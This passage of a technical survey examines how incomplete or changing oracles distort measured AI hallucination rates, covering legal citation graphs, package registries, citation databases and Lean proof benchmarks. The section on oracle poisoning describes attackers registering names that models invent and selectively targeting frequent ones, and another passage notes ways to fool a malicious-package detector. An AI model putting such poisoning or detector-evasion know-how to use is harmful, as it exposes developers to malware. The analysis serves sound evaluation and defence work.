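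The rate of invented references in published papers had not yet declined when the audits ended. The estimates by Zhao and colleagues were still rising in August 2025, and the *Lancet* audit found its highest rate in early 2026. At the main computing-education conference, Denny and colleagues confirmed 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings and 17 in those for 2026, where 2.3 percent of papers contained at least one. Papers often take many months to appear, so these references may have come from models that the papers' authors no longer use. Later audits will be needed to tell whether improved models have reduced the rate in published papers.

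## How a database's coverage sets the measured error rate

A short calculation shows how much the gaps in a database weaken the evidence from a miss.

Suppose that a share f of the items a model cites are fabrications, and that the oracle contains a share c of the real ones. Suppose also that the oracle never contains a fabrication, so every fabrication is a miss. The misses are then all the fabrications plus the real items that the oracle lacks:

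miss rate = f + (1 − f)(1 − c).

The share of misses that are fabrications is f divided by this rate.

For example, if a model gives 10,000 citations, of which 1 percent are fabricated, and the database covers 95 percent of the real ones, the database will lack all 100 fabricated citations and 495 of the 9,900 real ones. Only about 17 percent of the missing citations are then fabricated. If coverage is 99.9 percent, the database lacks only about ten of the real citations, and 91 percent of the missing ones are fabricated.

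| Coverage | Miss rate if 1% are fabricated | Fabricated share of misses | Miss rate if 20% are fabricated | Fabricated share of misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20.8% | 5% | 36.0% | 56% |
| 95% | 6.0% | 17% | 24.0% | 83% |
| 99% | 2.0% | 50% | 20.8% | 96% |
| 99.9% | 1.1% | 91% | 20.1% | nearly 100% |

The same database can therefore be good enough for testing a model that fabricates often but useless for one that rarely does. As models improve, the database's coverage has to improve too, or most of the items flagged as fabricated will be real ones missing from the database.

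A researcher who knows the coverage can work backwards from the miss rate m to the fabrication rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the general formula, which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator and also use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If s is the share of fabrications that the oracle reports as missing, then

f = (m + c − 1) / (c + s − 1).

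When the oracle finds no match for any fabrication, s is 1 and the denominator is c. A miss rate of 5.95 percent with 95 percent coverage gives f = 0.0095 / 0.95, or 1 percent, as in the example.

The estimate is very sensitive to the coverage figure. Assuming 96 percent coverage instead of 95 doubles the estimate to 2 percent, and assuming 94 percent puts it slightly below zero, which is impossible. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, which here means when coverage is poor and the correction is most needed.

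Coverage also has to be measured on the items that models cite. A database might contain half of a country's laws but 98 percent of those that models cite, because models mostly cite well-known ones.

Another option is to label doubtful cases separately, which shows how uncertain the error rate is. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* checked 40,840 citations and labelled 21.7 percent real, 42.9 percent fabricated and 35.4 percent unverifiable. The unverifiable group includes US court decisions that CourtListener could not match, because the academic databases don't cover case law and a miss there isn't evidence of fabrication. If the other labels are correct, the fabrication rate is 42.9 percent if every unverifiable citation is real and 78.3 percent if none is.

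### The same answers against two databases

Ovcharov's comparison of two versions of a Ukrainian legal database shows how much coverage can change the measured error rate. The database is a citation graph whose records each link a court decision to a legal provision it cites. A provision counts as existing if at least one decision in the graph cites it.

Four models each answered 100 questions from seven areas of law, with instructions to cite specific articles. A program extracted the citations to sixteen legal codes and the Constitution, looked each one up, and calculated the share of each answer's citations that it found. Ovcharov then averaged these shares, leaving out the six to nine answers per model that cited nothing.

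The sparse version of the graph, from May 2026, had about 467,000 records from roughly 33,000 decisions. The dense version, built later from the same national register, had 331 million records from 58 million decisions. The table compares the results for the same 400 answers.

| Model | Citations | Missing from sparse graph | Missing from dense graph | Average share missing, sparse | Average share missing, dense |
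|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 483 | 129 | 1 | 14.5% | 0.3% |
| Mistral Pixtral Large | 424 | 90 | 1 | 17.7% | 0.2% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 386 | 87 | 1 | 17.8% | 0.1% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 361 | 80 | 1 | 20.9% | 1.1% |

The models' ranking changed along with the rates. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked first on the sparse graph and third on the dense one, where Nova Pro ranked first.

Even on the sparse graph, the models' ranking depended on how Ovcharov averaged the results. Haiku had the lowest average share of missing citations per answer, but 27 percent of all its citations were missing, the highest share of the four models. Its missing citations were concentrated in answers with many citations, and the per-answer average counts every answer equally.

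On the dense graph, each of the four models had one missing citation, so their averages differ only because of how many other articles were cited in the same answer. Nova Lite's missing article was the only citation in its answer, and one complete failure among 91 answers gives an average of 1.1 percent, several times higher than the other models' averages. Nova Pro's missing article was in an answer with several other citations, so it barely affected the average.

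The sparse graph could also have misled readers into thinking the models were weak in family law and labour law. It contained an average of 46 to 76 percent of the articles they cited in family law, depending on the model, and 49 to 71 percent in labour law. On the dense graph, every model scored at least 96 percent in every subject.

Constitutional law had a perfect score on both graphs, but its score on the sparse graph was meaningless because that graph had no records of constitutional citations and the program accepted all such citations without checking them.

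The sparse graph could lack whole chapters of law. A fifth system, which searched court decisions before answering, cited Articles 461 to 466 of the Customs Code in reply to a question about customs violations. Those articles make up the chapter on that subject. The graph contained none of them, so a sensible answer scored zero.

### Why rarely cited laws disappear first

The dense graph was larger than the sparse one and also recorded several types of citation that the sparse one lacked. To isolate the effect of coverage, Ovcharov randomly removed records from the dense graph to simulate smaller ones.

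Suppose each record has a probability p of being kept. The chance of losing any one record is 1 − p. A provision with k records disappears only if all of them are lost, which has a probability of (1 − p)^k if the losses are independent. The chance that the provision is still in the graph is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

The sparse graph had about 0.16 percent as many records as the full set in the simulation, so p is about 0.0016. A provision that courts have cited 10 times has a 1.6 percent chance of being present. The chance is 15 percent for a provision with 100 citations and 80 percent for one with 1,000. A lookup in such a graph mostly measures how often courts cite a provision and is weak evidence of whether it exists.

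Court citations are very unevenly distributed, which makes the coverage problem worse. *Automatic Construction of a Legal Citation Graph* (Ovcharov, 2026), which describes how the records were extracted, found that 6,168 provisions received 73.1 percent of all citations. A few procedural articles appear in millions of decisions. A small sample of decisions easily captures these articles but misses most other provisions.

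A sparse citation graph is especially likely to omit new laws. Courts cited Article 286-1 of the Criminal Code twice between 2007 and 2019, and 49,201 times from 2020 to 2026. At the sparse graph's sampling rate, the article would have had a 0.3 percent chance of appearing with the earlier count and would be almost certain to appear with the later one. If a model had cited the article before 2020, the citation would have looked invented.

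At the sparse graph's size, the simulation predicted the four models' scores with an average error of 1.8 percentage points. The only information it used about the models was which articles they had cited. The graph's limited coverage can therefore explain nearly all of the apparent fabrication.

The simulation also shows how large a graph has to be before its gaps stop mattering:

| Largest gap from the full-graph score, for any model | Records needed | Share of all records |
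|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 9.6 million | 3.2% |
| 2 percentage points | 54 million | 17.8% |
| 1 percentage point | 96 million | 31.6% |

The sparse graph had about a twentieth of the records needed to meet even the loosest of these standards. An error of one percentage point is large for models whose true rate may be a fraction of 1 percent. These thresholds apply only to this graph and these answers, because another country's courts will cite their laws in a different pattern.

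Ovcharov acknowledges that real databases don't grow by random sampling. A program that collects decisions court by court may gather everything from the commercial courts before it reaches family cases, so all of family law could be missing. Ovcharov did not simulate that kind of growth, and a database built that way might need more records than the table suggests. Because the original sparse graph no longer exists, Ovcharov could only compare the simulation with the scores published for that graph.

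Researchers who study knowledge graphs, which store facts such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" as linked pairs, have the same difficulty. A model may predict a true fact that nobody has entered yet, and a naive test will mark it wrong. *Rethinking Knowledge Graph Evaluation Under the Open-World Assumption* (2022) analyses mathematically how such gaps lower scores and make them inconsistent. *Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2026) proposes that a good measure should give a model the same score after true facts are removed from the graph. The share of citations missing from a database does not meet this condition.

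### Checking the flags against the laws themselves

The dense graph gave lower fabrication rates, but these may be inaccurate, since a graph that accepts almost any citation would also produce low rates. Ovcharov therefore compared flagged citations with a separate register built from the texts of the laws, which does not depend on what courts have cited.

The sparse graph had flagged 54 different articles cited by the fifth system, which searched court decisions, and all 54 were real. Ovcharov did not run the same check on the four models' 386 citations that were missing from the sparse graph, but all except four of those were in the dense graph, so courts had cited the articles.

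All 54 flags were false alarms, and the experiment did not test whether the graph would catch a fabrication. In the later version of the paper, Ovcharov therefore rejects the first version's interpretation that the detector was cautious and might flag too much but would never miss a fabrication.

The dense graph flagged only four articles, one from each model:

- Article 393 of the Housing Code does not exist, because the code ends at Article 193.
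- Article 1522 of the Civil Code does not exist either, because that code ends at Article 1308.
- Article 210 of the Labour Code is real and in force, but no decision in the graph cites it.
- Article 261 of the Labour Code is within the code's range of 265 articles but appears in no edition in the register. Parliament may have repealed it, or the register may be incomplete.

At least half of the dense graph's four flags were therefore correct, compared with none of the sparse graph's 54. Four flags are too few to estimate precision, but a person can look up each one.

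The dense graph also contains invalid entries. It lists 356 constitutional articles, although the Ukrainian Constitution has only 161, and some other entries are text fragments that the extraction program mistook for law numbers. A citation to an invented Article 200 might therefore pass. This breaks the assumption that every fabrication is a miss, so the true fabrication rate could be higher than the rate based on the four flags. The program also ignored citations to laws outside the sixteen codes and the Constitution, where models may fabricate more.

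### Can an existence check rank models?

Ovcharov also used a bootstrap to test whether the differences between the four models could be due to the choice of questions. This method draws 100 questions at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculates every model's average. Repeating this 5,000 times shows how much the gap between two models varies between draws.

None of the six pairs of models differed reliably at any graph density. Ovcharov concludes that no level of coverage makes an existence check both valid and able to rank models. Scores vary between models when the graph is sparse, but the variation reflects gaps in the records. A dense graph gives trustworthy labels, but every model then scores almost 100 percent.

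The bootstrap didn't separate the models on the sparse graph either, which weakens the first half of this dilemma. The second half depends heavily on sample size. Ovcharov accepts that more questions would eventually reveal any real difference, and limits the claim to evaluations of the usual size.

Suppose one model fabricates 0.2 percent of its citations and another 1 percent. By a standard calculation, a test needs about 1,500 citations from each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference, assuming the citations are independent. Ovcharov had between 361 and 483, so around 400 questions would have been enough. Distinguishing 0.2 percent from 0.3 percent would take about 39,000 from each.

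A similar number of questions can be enough when models fabricate more. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 prompts for US legal documents and collected more than 8,000 case citations. GPT-5.1 hallucinated 6.57 percent of its citations, compared with 1.23 percent for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.001). The hallucinated citations include those that lead to a real case with a different name, so these rates measure slightly more than whether the cited case exists.

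Ovcharov expects coverage to be a worse problem for court decisions than for statutes, but did not test this. Liu and colleagues note that many US opinions are available only from commercial services. They reduced the problem by also checking Westlaw, a subscription database. A researcher without a subscription would have left more citations unresolved and had a less reliable comparison.

Churilov's results with package registries are a more direct counterexample. Correcting the oracle lowered every model's measured error rate but raised the number of model pairs with a statistically significant difference from five out of ten to seven. Churilov had nearly 40,000 answers from each model, and the corrected rates were still far enough above zero for real differences to be detectable.

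An incomplete database can still rank models correctly. The miss rate is 1 − c(1 − f), where c is the share of a model's real citations that the database covers and f is the model's fabrication rate. If coverage is the same for two models, the gap between their miss rates is c times the gap between their fabrication rates, so poor coverage narrows the gap but doesn't reverse it. The ranking becomes unreliable when the database covers one model's real citations better than the other's and both models fabricate so little that the difference in coverage outweighs the difference in fabrication rates.

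Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, found that the share of academic references with no good match in three databases ranged from 11.4 to 56.8 percent across ten models. These rates are too high as estimates of fabrication, since 8 of 75 sampled references labelled as hallucinated turned out to be real. The order of the best and worst models is probably still right. If they fabricated equally often, the databases' coverage of the worst model's real references would have to be less than half their coverage of the best model's, which is hard to believe.

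In *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) asked 33 models 500 questions based on court decisions and checked the cited sections against a collection of Thai statutes that includes past versions. They excluded citations when the collection couldn't settle whether the provision existed, as with some ministerial regulations and repealed laws. This keeps gaps in the collection from counting against a model, but invented regulations may also go uncounted.

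When the models answered from memory, the weakest invented 53 percent of the sections they cited, and several others invented more than 20 percent. Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of its 6,157, Claude Fable 5.2 one of 4,940 and Gemini 4 Hydrogen four of 4,489. The check separates the weak models from the strong ones, but it can't reliably rank the strongest, even with ten times as many citations as Ovcharov had from each model.

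The strongest models still differed in how well they answered. Again working from memory, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.40 and Gemini 4 Hydrogen 6.63 on a ten-point scale based on the Thai bar examination. A model judge gave these scores, so they are not deterministic labels, but they measure answer quality, which an existence check can't detect.

Models cite the wrong law far more often than they invent one. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, used a model judge to classify 5,140 legal citations from 15 models. They found that 45.2 percent referred to a real law or article that didn't support the claim, and 1.6 percent referred to one that didn't exist. The share of correct citations ranged from 23.1 percent for the worst model to 90.3 percent for the best. A legal team checked a sample and agreed with the model judge in 91 percent of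 cases on whether an answer contained a wrong or invented citation.

Ovcharov's dilemma therefore applies to strong models tested on a modest number of questions, not to existence checks in general. It will apply more often as more models come close to inventing no laws. An evaluator choosing between two leading models will learn little from counting invented laws, but the count can rule out a weak model quickly and cheaply.

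### Systems that search the oracle's own sources

Ovcharov's fifth system, LEX Chat, combined Claude Sonnet 4 with a search tool that retrieved Ukrainian court decisions and legislation. The decisions came from the same register as the citation graph. If LEX Chat repeats an article cited in a decision it retrieved, and the graph was built from a set that includes that decision, the article is certain to be in the graph. In the formula, coverage for such citations is 100 percent, even if it is lower for a model that answers from memory.

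LEX Chat came first on the sparse graph, where an average of 87.3 percent of its citations were found, compared with 85.5 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. The first version of Ovcharov's paper took this as evidence that search makes legal citations more reliable, and recommended search over a larger model. The later version drops that conclusion because nobody can tell how much of the lead came from better citations and how much from the shared source. On the dense graph, LEX Chat scored 100 percent, but the weakest other model scored 98.9 percent.

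LEX Chat also cited nothing in 21 of its 100 answers, compared with six to nine for the other models. The average leaves out answers without citations, so a system can improve its score by citing only when its confidence is high. That may be good behaviour, but the higher score doesn't necessarily reflect greater knowledge of the law.

Overlap between a model's search tool and the oracle matters much less when their shared source is nearly complete. In the Thai test, Akarajaradwong and colleagues also gave the models a tool that searched the law in force. The models that made heavy use of it all invented few or no sections, while some that rarely or never used it still invented around a fifth of those they cited. The tool and the oracle drew on the same collection of statutes, but a section in that collection is almost always real, so the models that searched did invent fewer sections. The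 result shows which models look things up rather than what they know from memory, which was tested separately.

Even a nearly complete source can contain errors, and they go undetected when the system being tested searches the same source. If the system repeats a misprinted article number from a decision it retrieved, a graph built from that decision will contain the same number, so the article will be marked as existing. Ovcharov sees no way to make the comparison fair except to build the oracle from a source the system cannot search.

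## What happens to labels when the record changes

Registries and databases keep changing after a model has answered. A package name that a model invented may exist by the time a researcher looks it up, and would then count as real.

Other changes cause the opposite error, or leave a label that nobody can check.

| Later change | What a lookup then returns | Effect on the label of an earlier answer |
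|---|---|---|
| Somebody registers a name that a model invented | Exists | An invention counts as real |
| A registry deletes a package | Absent | A real package counts as invented |
| Parliament repeals a provision | Absent, if the register holds only current law | A real provision counts as invented |
| A journal retracts a paper | Exists, because the DOI normally still works | The label is still right but doesn't show the retraction |
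| A database adds an entry for an invented paper | Exists | An invention counts as real |
| The database's owner overwrites the old records | Whatever the new records contain | Nobody can check the original label |

### Dating labels to the moment of generation

A model's error rate has to be measured against the record as it stood when the model answered. Otherwise the rate would fall whenever people registered package names the model had invented, even though the model stayed the same. Somebody about to run an install command needs to know what the name refers to now, because pip downloads whatever package currently has that name. A name that somebody registers after the answer therefore needs two labels, one showing that the model invented it and one showing that it is now installable.

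To label an old answer correctly, a researcher needs the time of the answer, the item's creation date and the oracle's raw response. npm publishes a creation time for each package. For PyPI, Churilov used the date of the earliest file upload still visible. If a package's owner had deleted the first files, the package would look newer than it is, and a correct mention of it could be labelled an invention. For malware that PyPI had removed, Churilov could only estimate the year from entries in OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities and malicious packages.

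Churilov checked 2,464 names against the live registries. Of these, 2,257 were still missing, 161 belonged to packages that already existed when the model named them, 25 belonged to packages that somebody registered afterwards, and 21 remained unknown. The old package lists had wrongly marked the 161 as invented, and a live lookup without creation dates would have wrongly marked the 25 as real. In this study, outdated lists caused more than six times as many labelling errors as later registrations would have.

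Researchers also have to keep the models' answers, because some mistakes can't be found without them. Earlier versions of the study reported 109 PyPI names that all five models had invented, but when Churilov recounted from the stored answers, he got 121.

### How often people register invented names

Churilov could test whether publishing invented names attracts registrations because some of them became public by mistake. On 29 April 2026, Churilov sent PyPI's security team and Socket, a software-security company, a list of names that all five models invent. The next day Churilov put the list in a public code repository, where it stayed until 7 November. The names that only some of the models invented never became public, so they provide a comparison.

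By 7 November, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or 1.1 percent. They had registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, so the two rates were almost the same. The median delay for the 24 was 89 days.

Names that every model invents may attract attackers whether or not anyone publishes them. For the main comparison, Churilov therefore used unpublished names that exactly four of the five models invent, and matched the published and unpublished names for length and frequency. People had registered none of the 87 published names and 2 of the 101 unpublished ones. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 6.9 percentage points lower for published names to 2.5 points higher, so publication may still have a small effect. With groups of this size, the study could reliably detect only a large effect, such as a rise in registrations from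 1 percent to about 10.5 percent of names. An archived copy of the published list had 20 downloads, but it is unclear how many people saw the list.

Researchers and defenders also reserve names, so a registration is not necessarily an attack. Of the 24 unpublished names, one led to malware, which npm removed, and another led to an empty package whose owner described it as a reservation. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. The one published name led to an empty package.

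The 25 registrations also exclude names that attackers had used before the models answered. At least 23 of the names the models suggested had once hosted malware, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI. npm keeps such a name and puts a placeholder under it, so a lookup returns "exists". PyPI had deleted its ten packages, so a lookup finds nothing, although the packages were once real. Neither lookup shows that the name once hosted malware. Churilov considers these names natural targets for attackers because models keep suggesting them after the registries have removed the malware.

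### Oracle poisoning

Late registrations do more damage when researchers train a model on the labels. Spracklen and colleagues call the problem oracle poisoning, in which an attacker changes the oracle's records so that it accepts what it should reject. In one of their examples, a model writes a plotting script that imports the real package `matplotlib` and an invented one, `quickplot`. Their training method, which takes its labels from PyPI, should favour `matplotlib` and suppress `quickplot`.

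Now suppose an attacker registers `quickplot` before the researchers copy PyPI's list of names. The lookup finds both packages, so training could make the model recommend both more often, including the attacker's. Spracklen and colleagues point out that the failure goes unnoticed, because nothing in the process distinguishes a malicious registration from an ordinary new package. If the researchers test the model against the same list, its measured hallucination rate will fall, because `quickplot` no longer counts as an error.

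At the rate Churilov measured, people would register about 11 of every 1,000 invented names within six months, and some of those registrations would be harmless. Accidental poisoning on that scale would affect few labels in a training set.

A deliberate attack could be much more concentrated. Registration is free, and Churilov spent only about $1,160 on model use to collect the names that five models invent. Spracklen and colleagues trained on reworded versions of just 20 prompts from an existing set that other researchers can also obtain. An attacker who ran the same prompts could see which invented names came up most often and register only those. The average registration rate is a poor guide to the effect of such an attack. Spracklen and colleagues describe the attack as a limitation of their method but don't measure how much it would change a model's recommendations.

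One recommendation is to train only on a registry snapshot audited for malicious packages. Freezing a snapshot does not remove malicious packages registered before it was taken.

### Checking a package's age and owner

An audit needs evidence beyond a package's existence, such as the age and author data that Hillah and colleagues use. Their ten additional flags involved two packages. `pyzenith` had been on PyPI since 18 December 2025 and had 18 releases, while `chartcraft` dated from 19 March 2026 and had two. Neither named an author, and both were less than 180 days old when the researchers checked on 23 May, so each received a probability of 0.30.

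That is a weak warning, because a system that blocks packages above 0.5 would let both through. It is also temporary, because `pyzenith` reached 180 days on 16 June, after which the rule would no longer flag it, even if nobody had examined it.

Old packages can be dangerous too. *CHASE* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious PyPI packages, describes one that stole login details for Amazon's cloud service. It was on PyPI from March 2021 until researchers discovered it in November 2024, and was downloaded 37,100 times. An age rule would have stopped flagging it after six months. *CHASE* also notes that an update can turn a harmless package malicious, and that PyPI's rules let a new owner take over an abandoned name. A lookup returns "exists" both before and after either change.

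Raj and Sahu pass every package that exists on PyPI to a classifier, which relies mainly on whether the entry lists maintainers and links to GitHub. Their detector flagged 179 package mentions, 90 of them for packages that exist on PyPI. They conclude that about half of the hallucinated recommendations were "squats or low-quality lookalikes".

Many of the 90 flags may come from correct code, because 52 of them are for import names of well-known packages. `pil` accounts for 36, and `PIL` is the correct import name for Pillow, a popular image library. The other 16 are for `faiss`, `tabula`, `camelot` and `skimage`. The detector has a table of import names but checks it only after PyPI returns 404, so that an attacker can't get a malicious package accepted by registering it under an import name. But somebody had already registered `pil`, so the lookup succeeded, the detector skipped the table,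 and the classifier assessed the wrong package. Registering an import name can therefore cause the detector to flag correct code.

Raj and Sahu say they have not audited these packages. They found that PyPI's public interface shows no maintainers for most projects, which makes one of their two main clues unreliable. An attacker could weaken the other clue by adding a GitHub link, a trick they did not test.

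### Citation databases that absorb invented papers

A false entry can get into a citation database without an attacker. If a published paper cites an invented work, Google Scholar may create an entry for that work from the paper's reference list, and anyone who later searches for the title will find it.

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined 17,842 papers from three language-processing conferences. They found 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025 with at least one reference that was invented or wrong in several important details. When they looked for the sources of such errors, they found false entries in the databases themselves. For example, Google Scholar listed a nonexistent paper on attack prompts under a 2024 conference, and at least two other papers cite it.

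Databases also damage the records of real papers. Semantic Scholar had cut one title down to "A systematic evaluation of large language models for natural", without the final words "language generation tasks". Sakai and colleagues compare titles by counting edits, and 26 of this title's 86 characters are missing, which gives a similarity of

1 − 26/86 ≈ 0.70.

The cut-off for a match is 0.9, so an author who copied the shortened title from Semantic Scholar would appear to have cited a paper that doesn't exist. In another case, both databases had left out the first author of a report by OpenAI, so a correct reference would not match the record. Incorrect details in that record had spread to hundreds of later citations.

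Because of these errors, Sakai and colleagues argue that an invented reference doesn't prove that the author who cited it used AI. The author may have copied it from a database in good faith. They recommend taking references from primary sources, such as a conference's own archive.

Zhao and colleagues looked for references that match no real publication but that Google Scholar already lists because other papers cite them. The share of such references has risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections they studied.

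Their own method is vulnerable to this because it accepts titles that several papers cite, so an invented title passes once enough authors have copied it. The rule is useful because some real but obscure works appear in Google Scholar only through citations. A stricter checker could accept a work only if it finds the work itself, a publisher's page or a working DOI, and label everything else unknown. It would accept fewer invented works but also label more real books and reports unknown.

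### Repealed laws and a lost database

Legal records have the opposite problem, because real provisions disappear. An example is Article 261 of the Ukrainian Labour Code, the only flagged article that Ovcharov could not classify. The register of legislation holds 249 current entries for that code and 36,769 historical ones. The register includes Articles 263 and 265 but not 261, 262 or 264.

Ovcharov thinks repeal is the most likely explanation. A repealed article has no text in the consolidated code, so a program that only saves articles with text would skip it in every edition. But gaps in the historical records would look the same. If parliament did repeal the article, the model cited outdated law rather than inventing an article. A register could settle such cases by keeping an entry for each repealed provision, with the dates it was in force.

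A lookup in a database of court citations goes on returning "exists" for a repealed provision long after the repeal, because old decisions still cite the provision.

A scheduled update overwrote the sparser version of this database within about ten weeks of the first evaluation, without anyone deciding to delete it. Ovcharov still has the models' answers and a count of the old records, but only a later approximation of how many court decisions those records came from.

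The snapshot was also poorly documented, which misled readers. The first version of the paper said the database had about 502 million citation links, but that figure was for the whole extraction project. The table that the program queried had about 467,000. Ovcharov blames this mistake for the original misreading of the results and now recommends publishing the number of records, the number of decisions and the collection date with every score.

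### What it costs to keep labels usable

Saving a list of package names takes little storage. In July 2026, PyPI had about 857,000 names and npm about 4.2 million. At 20 characters per name, both lists would take up roughly 100 megabytes. Creation dates take longer to collect because each package needs a separate lookup. At one request per second, the limit that Churilov set for each server, collecting them all would take about ten days for PyPI and seven weeks for npm. Looking up only the names that a model mentions is much quicker. Each of Churilov's two rounds took less than an hour and a half.

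Citation databases are larger, and their owners may not allow copying. A researcher can still save the response to each query. A digital fingerprint of the response can show that a saved copy is unchanged, but nobody can reconstruct the response from the fingerprint.

Checking a name through two interfaces on two occasions, as Churilov did, protects against server faults and brief outages but not against poisoning. A malicious package on PyPI will appear in both interfaces every time.

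A recent snapshot used to label training data may contain names that attackers have registered. An old one lacks new legitimate packages, so training would teach the model to avoid those packages. Comparing two snapshots can reduce the work of an audit. If a model often produces a name that is in the newer snapshot but not the older one, a person should examine that package before it counts as valid. In Churilov's data, only 25 names would need this check for a six-month period. The comparison would miss names that attackers had registered before the older snapshot.

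Tools that protect users need current records. Hillah and colleagues advise repeating lookups periodically, partly because a package withdrawn after the first lookup would otherwise keep the label "real". Raj and Sahu expect their classifier to flag new legitimate packages for months after the packages are published. They suggest refreshing its list of popular packages every month and retraining the classifier every quarter, but have not yet done either.

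Ovcharov warns that scores from different snapshots are not comparable. A researcher who wants to add a new model to last year's ranking must therefore either check its answers against last year's snapshot or recheck every older model's answers against the new one. A researcher who has kept neither the old snapshot nor the old answers has to run the whole evaluation again.

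## What a proof checker certifies and what it leaves open

The proof checker Lean tests a proof against fixed rules of logic, so the result doesn't depend on how complete a database is or who has edited it. In a package registry, by contrast, an invented name can become real if someone registers it. An accepted proof is therefore the strongest label that any of these sources gives, but it applies only to the statement written in Lean's code, which may not be the statement somebody wanted to prove.

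### How Lean checks a proof

The following theorem says that subtracting 1 from a positive whole number makes it smaller:

```
theorem one_less
    (n : ℕ)
    (hn : 0 < n) :
    n - 1 < n := by
  omega
```

The first line names the theorem. The second introduces n as a natural number, which in Lean means 0, 1, 2 and so on. The third gives the hypothesis that n is greater than 0 and names it `hn`. The fourth contains the claim. The statement comes before `:=` and the proof after it. The proof is a single instruction, `omega`, which runs a program for simple whole-number arithmetic.

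Instructions like `omega` are called tactics. A tactic searches for a proof and writes it out in full as a proof term, an expression in Lean's basic language. The kernel then checks the term. According to Lean's manual, a bug in a tactic can't make a false theorem pass, because the kernel would reject the faulty term.

A person can also write the term directly:

`Nat.sub_lt hn Nat.zero_lt_one`

The library theorem `Nat.sub_lt` states that n − m < n whenever n and m are both greater than 0. Using it requires a proof of each condition. Here m is 1, so the hypothesis `hn` proves that n is greater than 0, and the library theorem `Nat.zero_lt_one` proves that 0 < 1. The kernel checks that each proof matches its condition, works out that the result is n − 1 < n, and compares this with the claim. Longer proofs consist of many more steps of this kind.

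An author who hasn't finished a proof can write `sorry` in its place. Lean then treats the theorem as an axiom, a statement accepted without proof, and issues a warning.

Lean keeps the full proof terms so that other people can recheck them with different software. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of these checkers, includes ones written in Rust, Haskell, C# and assembly language. A second checker applies the same logic through different code, so it can catch bugs in the first.

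### From a problem to a score

Researchers test provers, the models that write formal proofs, on benchmarks of a few hundred or a few thousand problems. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) divides the process of getting from a problem to a score into five steps and looks for faults in each.

| Step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Somebody states a problem in ordinary language | The problem is ambiguous or its claim is false |
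| A person or model translates it into Lean | The formal statement means something else |
| A prover writes a proof | The proof is wrong, or exploits a flaw in the software |
| The kernel checks the proof | Surrounding software reports success although the kernel never saw the proof |
| A program counts the accepted proofs | The score includes proofs that rely on extra axioms |

The kernel certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement. It doesn't check the original problem, its translation into that statement or the final count.

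One of the benchmarks, ProverBench, contains a problem that was wrong before anyone translated it. It gives the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. The pair x = 1, y = 4 solves the equation, with u = 2, but 1 + 2√3 is not a power of 2 + √3. The problem swaps x and u, an error that even a perfect translation would preserve.

### Statements that mean something else

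A faithful formalization is a formal statement that has the same meaning as the problem in ordinary language. Small changes can make a statement unfaithful. For example, deleting the third line of `one_less` allows n to be 0, which makes the theorem false because Lean calculates 0 − 1 as 0, and 0 is not less than 0.

Lean's functions must return a value for every input. There is no natural number below 0, so subtraction on natural numbers stops at 0 and 2 − 3 = 0. Lean's library also sets 2/0 = 0 and, for real numbers, √−1 = 0. These conventions don't cause contradictions, because the library's theorems include the conditions they need. For example, the theorem that x/x = 1 requires x not to be 0. But the conventions can change the meaning of a formula copied from a textbook.

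This happened to a problem in FormalMath, the largest of the benchmarks. The problem defines M as the set of values of a² + 1 and N as the set of values of b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. M contains 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on, and N contains all of these and also 1. In the Lean version, b is a natural number. For b = 1, the formula should give 1 − 4 + 5 = 2, but Lean calculates 1 − 4 as 0 and gets 5. The same happens for b = 3, so 2 is missing from N, and the claim that N contains all of M is false.

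A missing hypothesis can also make a true claim false. In one problem from CombiBench, a benchmark of counting problems, there are 997 points in a plane and the midpoint of every pair is coloured red. The solver has to show that there are at least 1,991 red points. An early Lean version didn't require the points to be different, so all 997 could be in the same place, which would give only one red point.

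The effect of a missing hypothesis can be hard to judge. ProofNet, a benchmark of university exercises, has a problem about linear maps that assumes a finite-dimensional space, but the Lean version omits that assumption. The Lean statement is more general than the exercise but still true, because the result also holds in infinite dimensions given the axiom of choice, one of Lean's standard axioms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues, however, call the missing hypothesis essential.

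Contradictory hypotheses make a theorem trivial to prove. Another FormalMath problem describes a sequence in which, for every positive n, the terms a_d for all the divisors d of n add up to 2ⁿ. The solver has to show that n divides aₙ. The Lean version applies the same condition to n = 0. Lean's library gives 0 an empty list of divisors, so the sum is 0, while 2⁰ is 1. The hypothesis therefore implies that 0 = 1, and any statement follows from that. Logicians call such a theorem vacuous. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, but the proof doesn't show that n divides aₙ in the original sequence.

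Some translations keep only the easy part of a problem. One problem in miniF2F, a benchmark of competition mathematics, defines an operation a ∗ b = aᵇ + bᵃ and requires a proof that 2 ∗ 6 = 100. A widely used translation leaves out the operation and requires only a proof that 2⁶ + 6² = 100. A 1983 olympiad problem requires the solver to prove an inequality and find when its two sides are equal, but several translations include only the inequality.

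### An audit of five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues checked 13 versions of miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench, including altered copies that other researchers had released. Together these contain 10,318 problems, many of them repeated. The team's programs search for risky patterns, such as a division, and try to prove from the hypotheses that each one is harmless. They report a division if they can't prove that its denominator is never 0.

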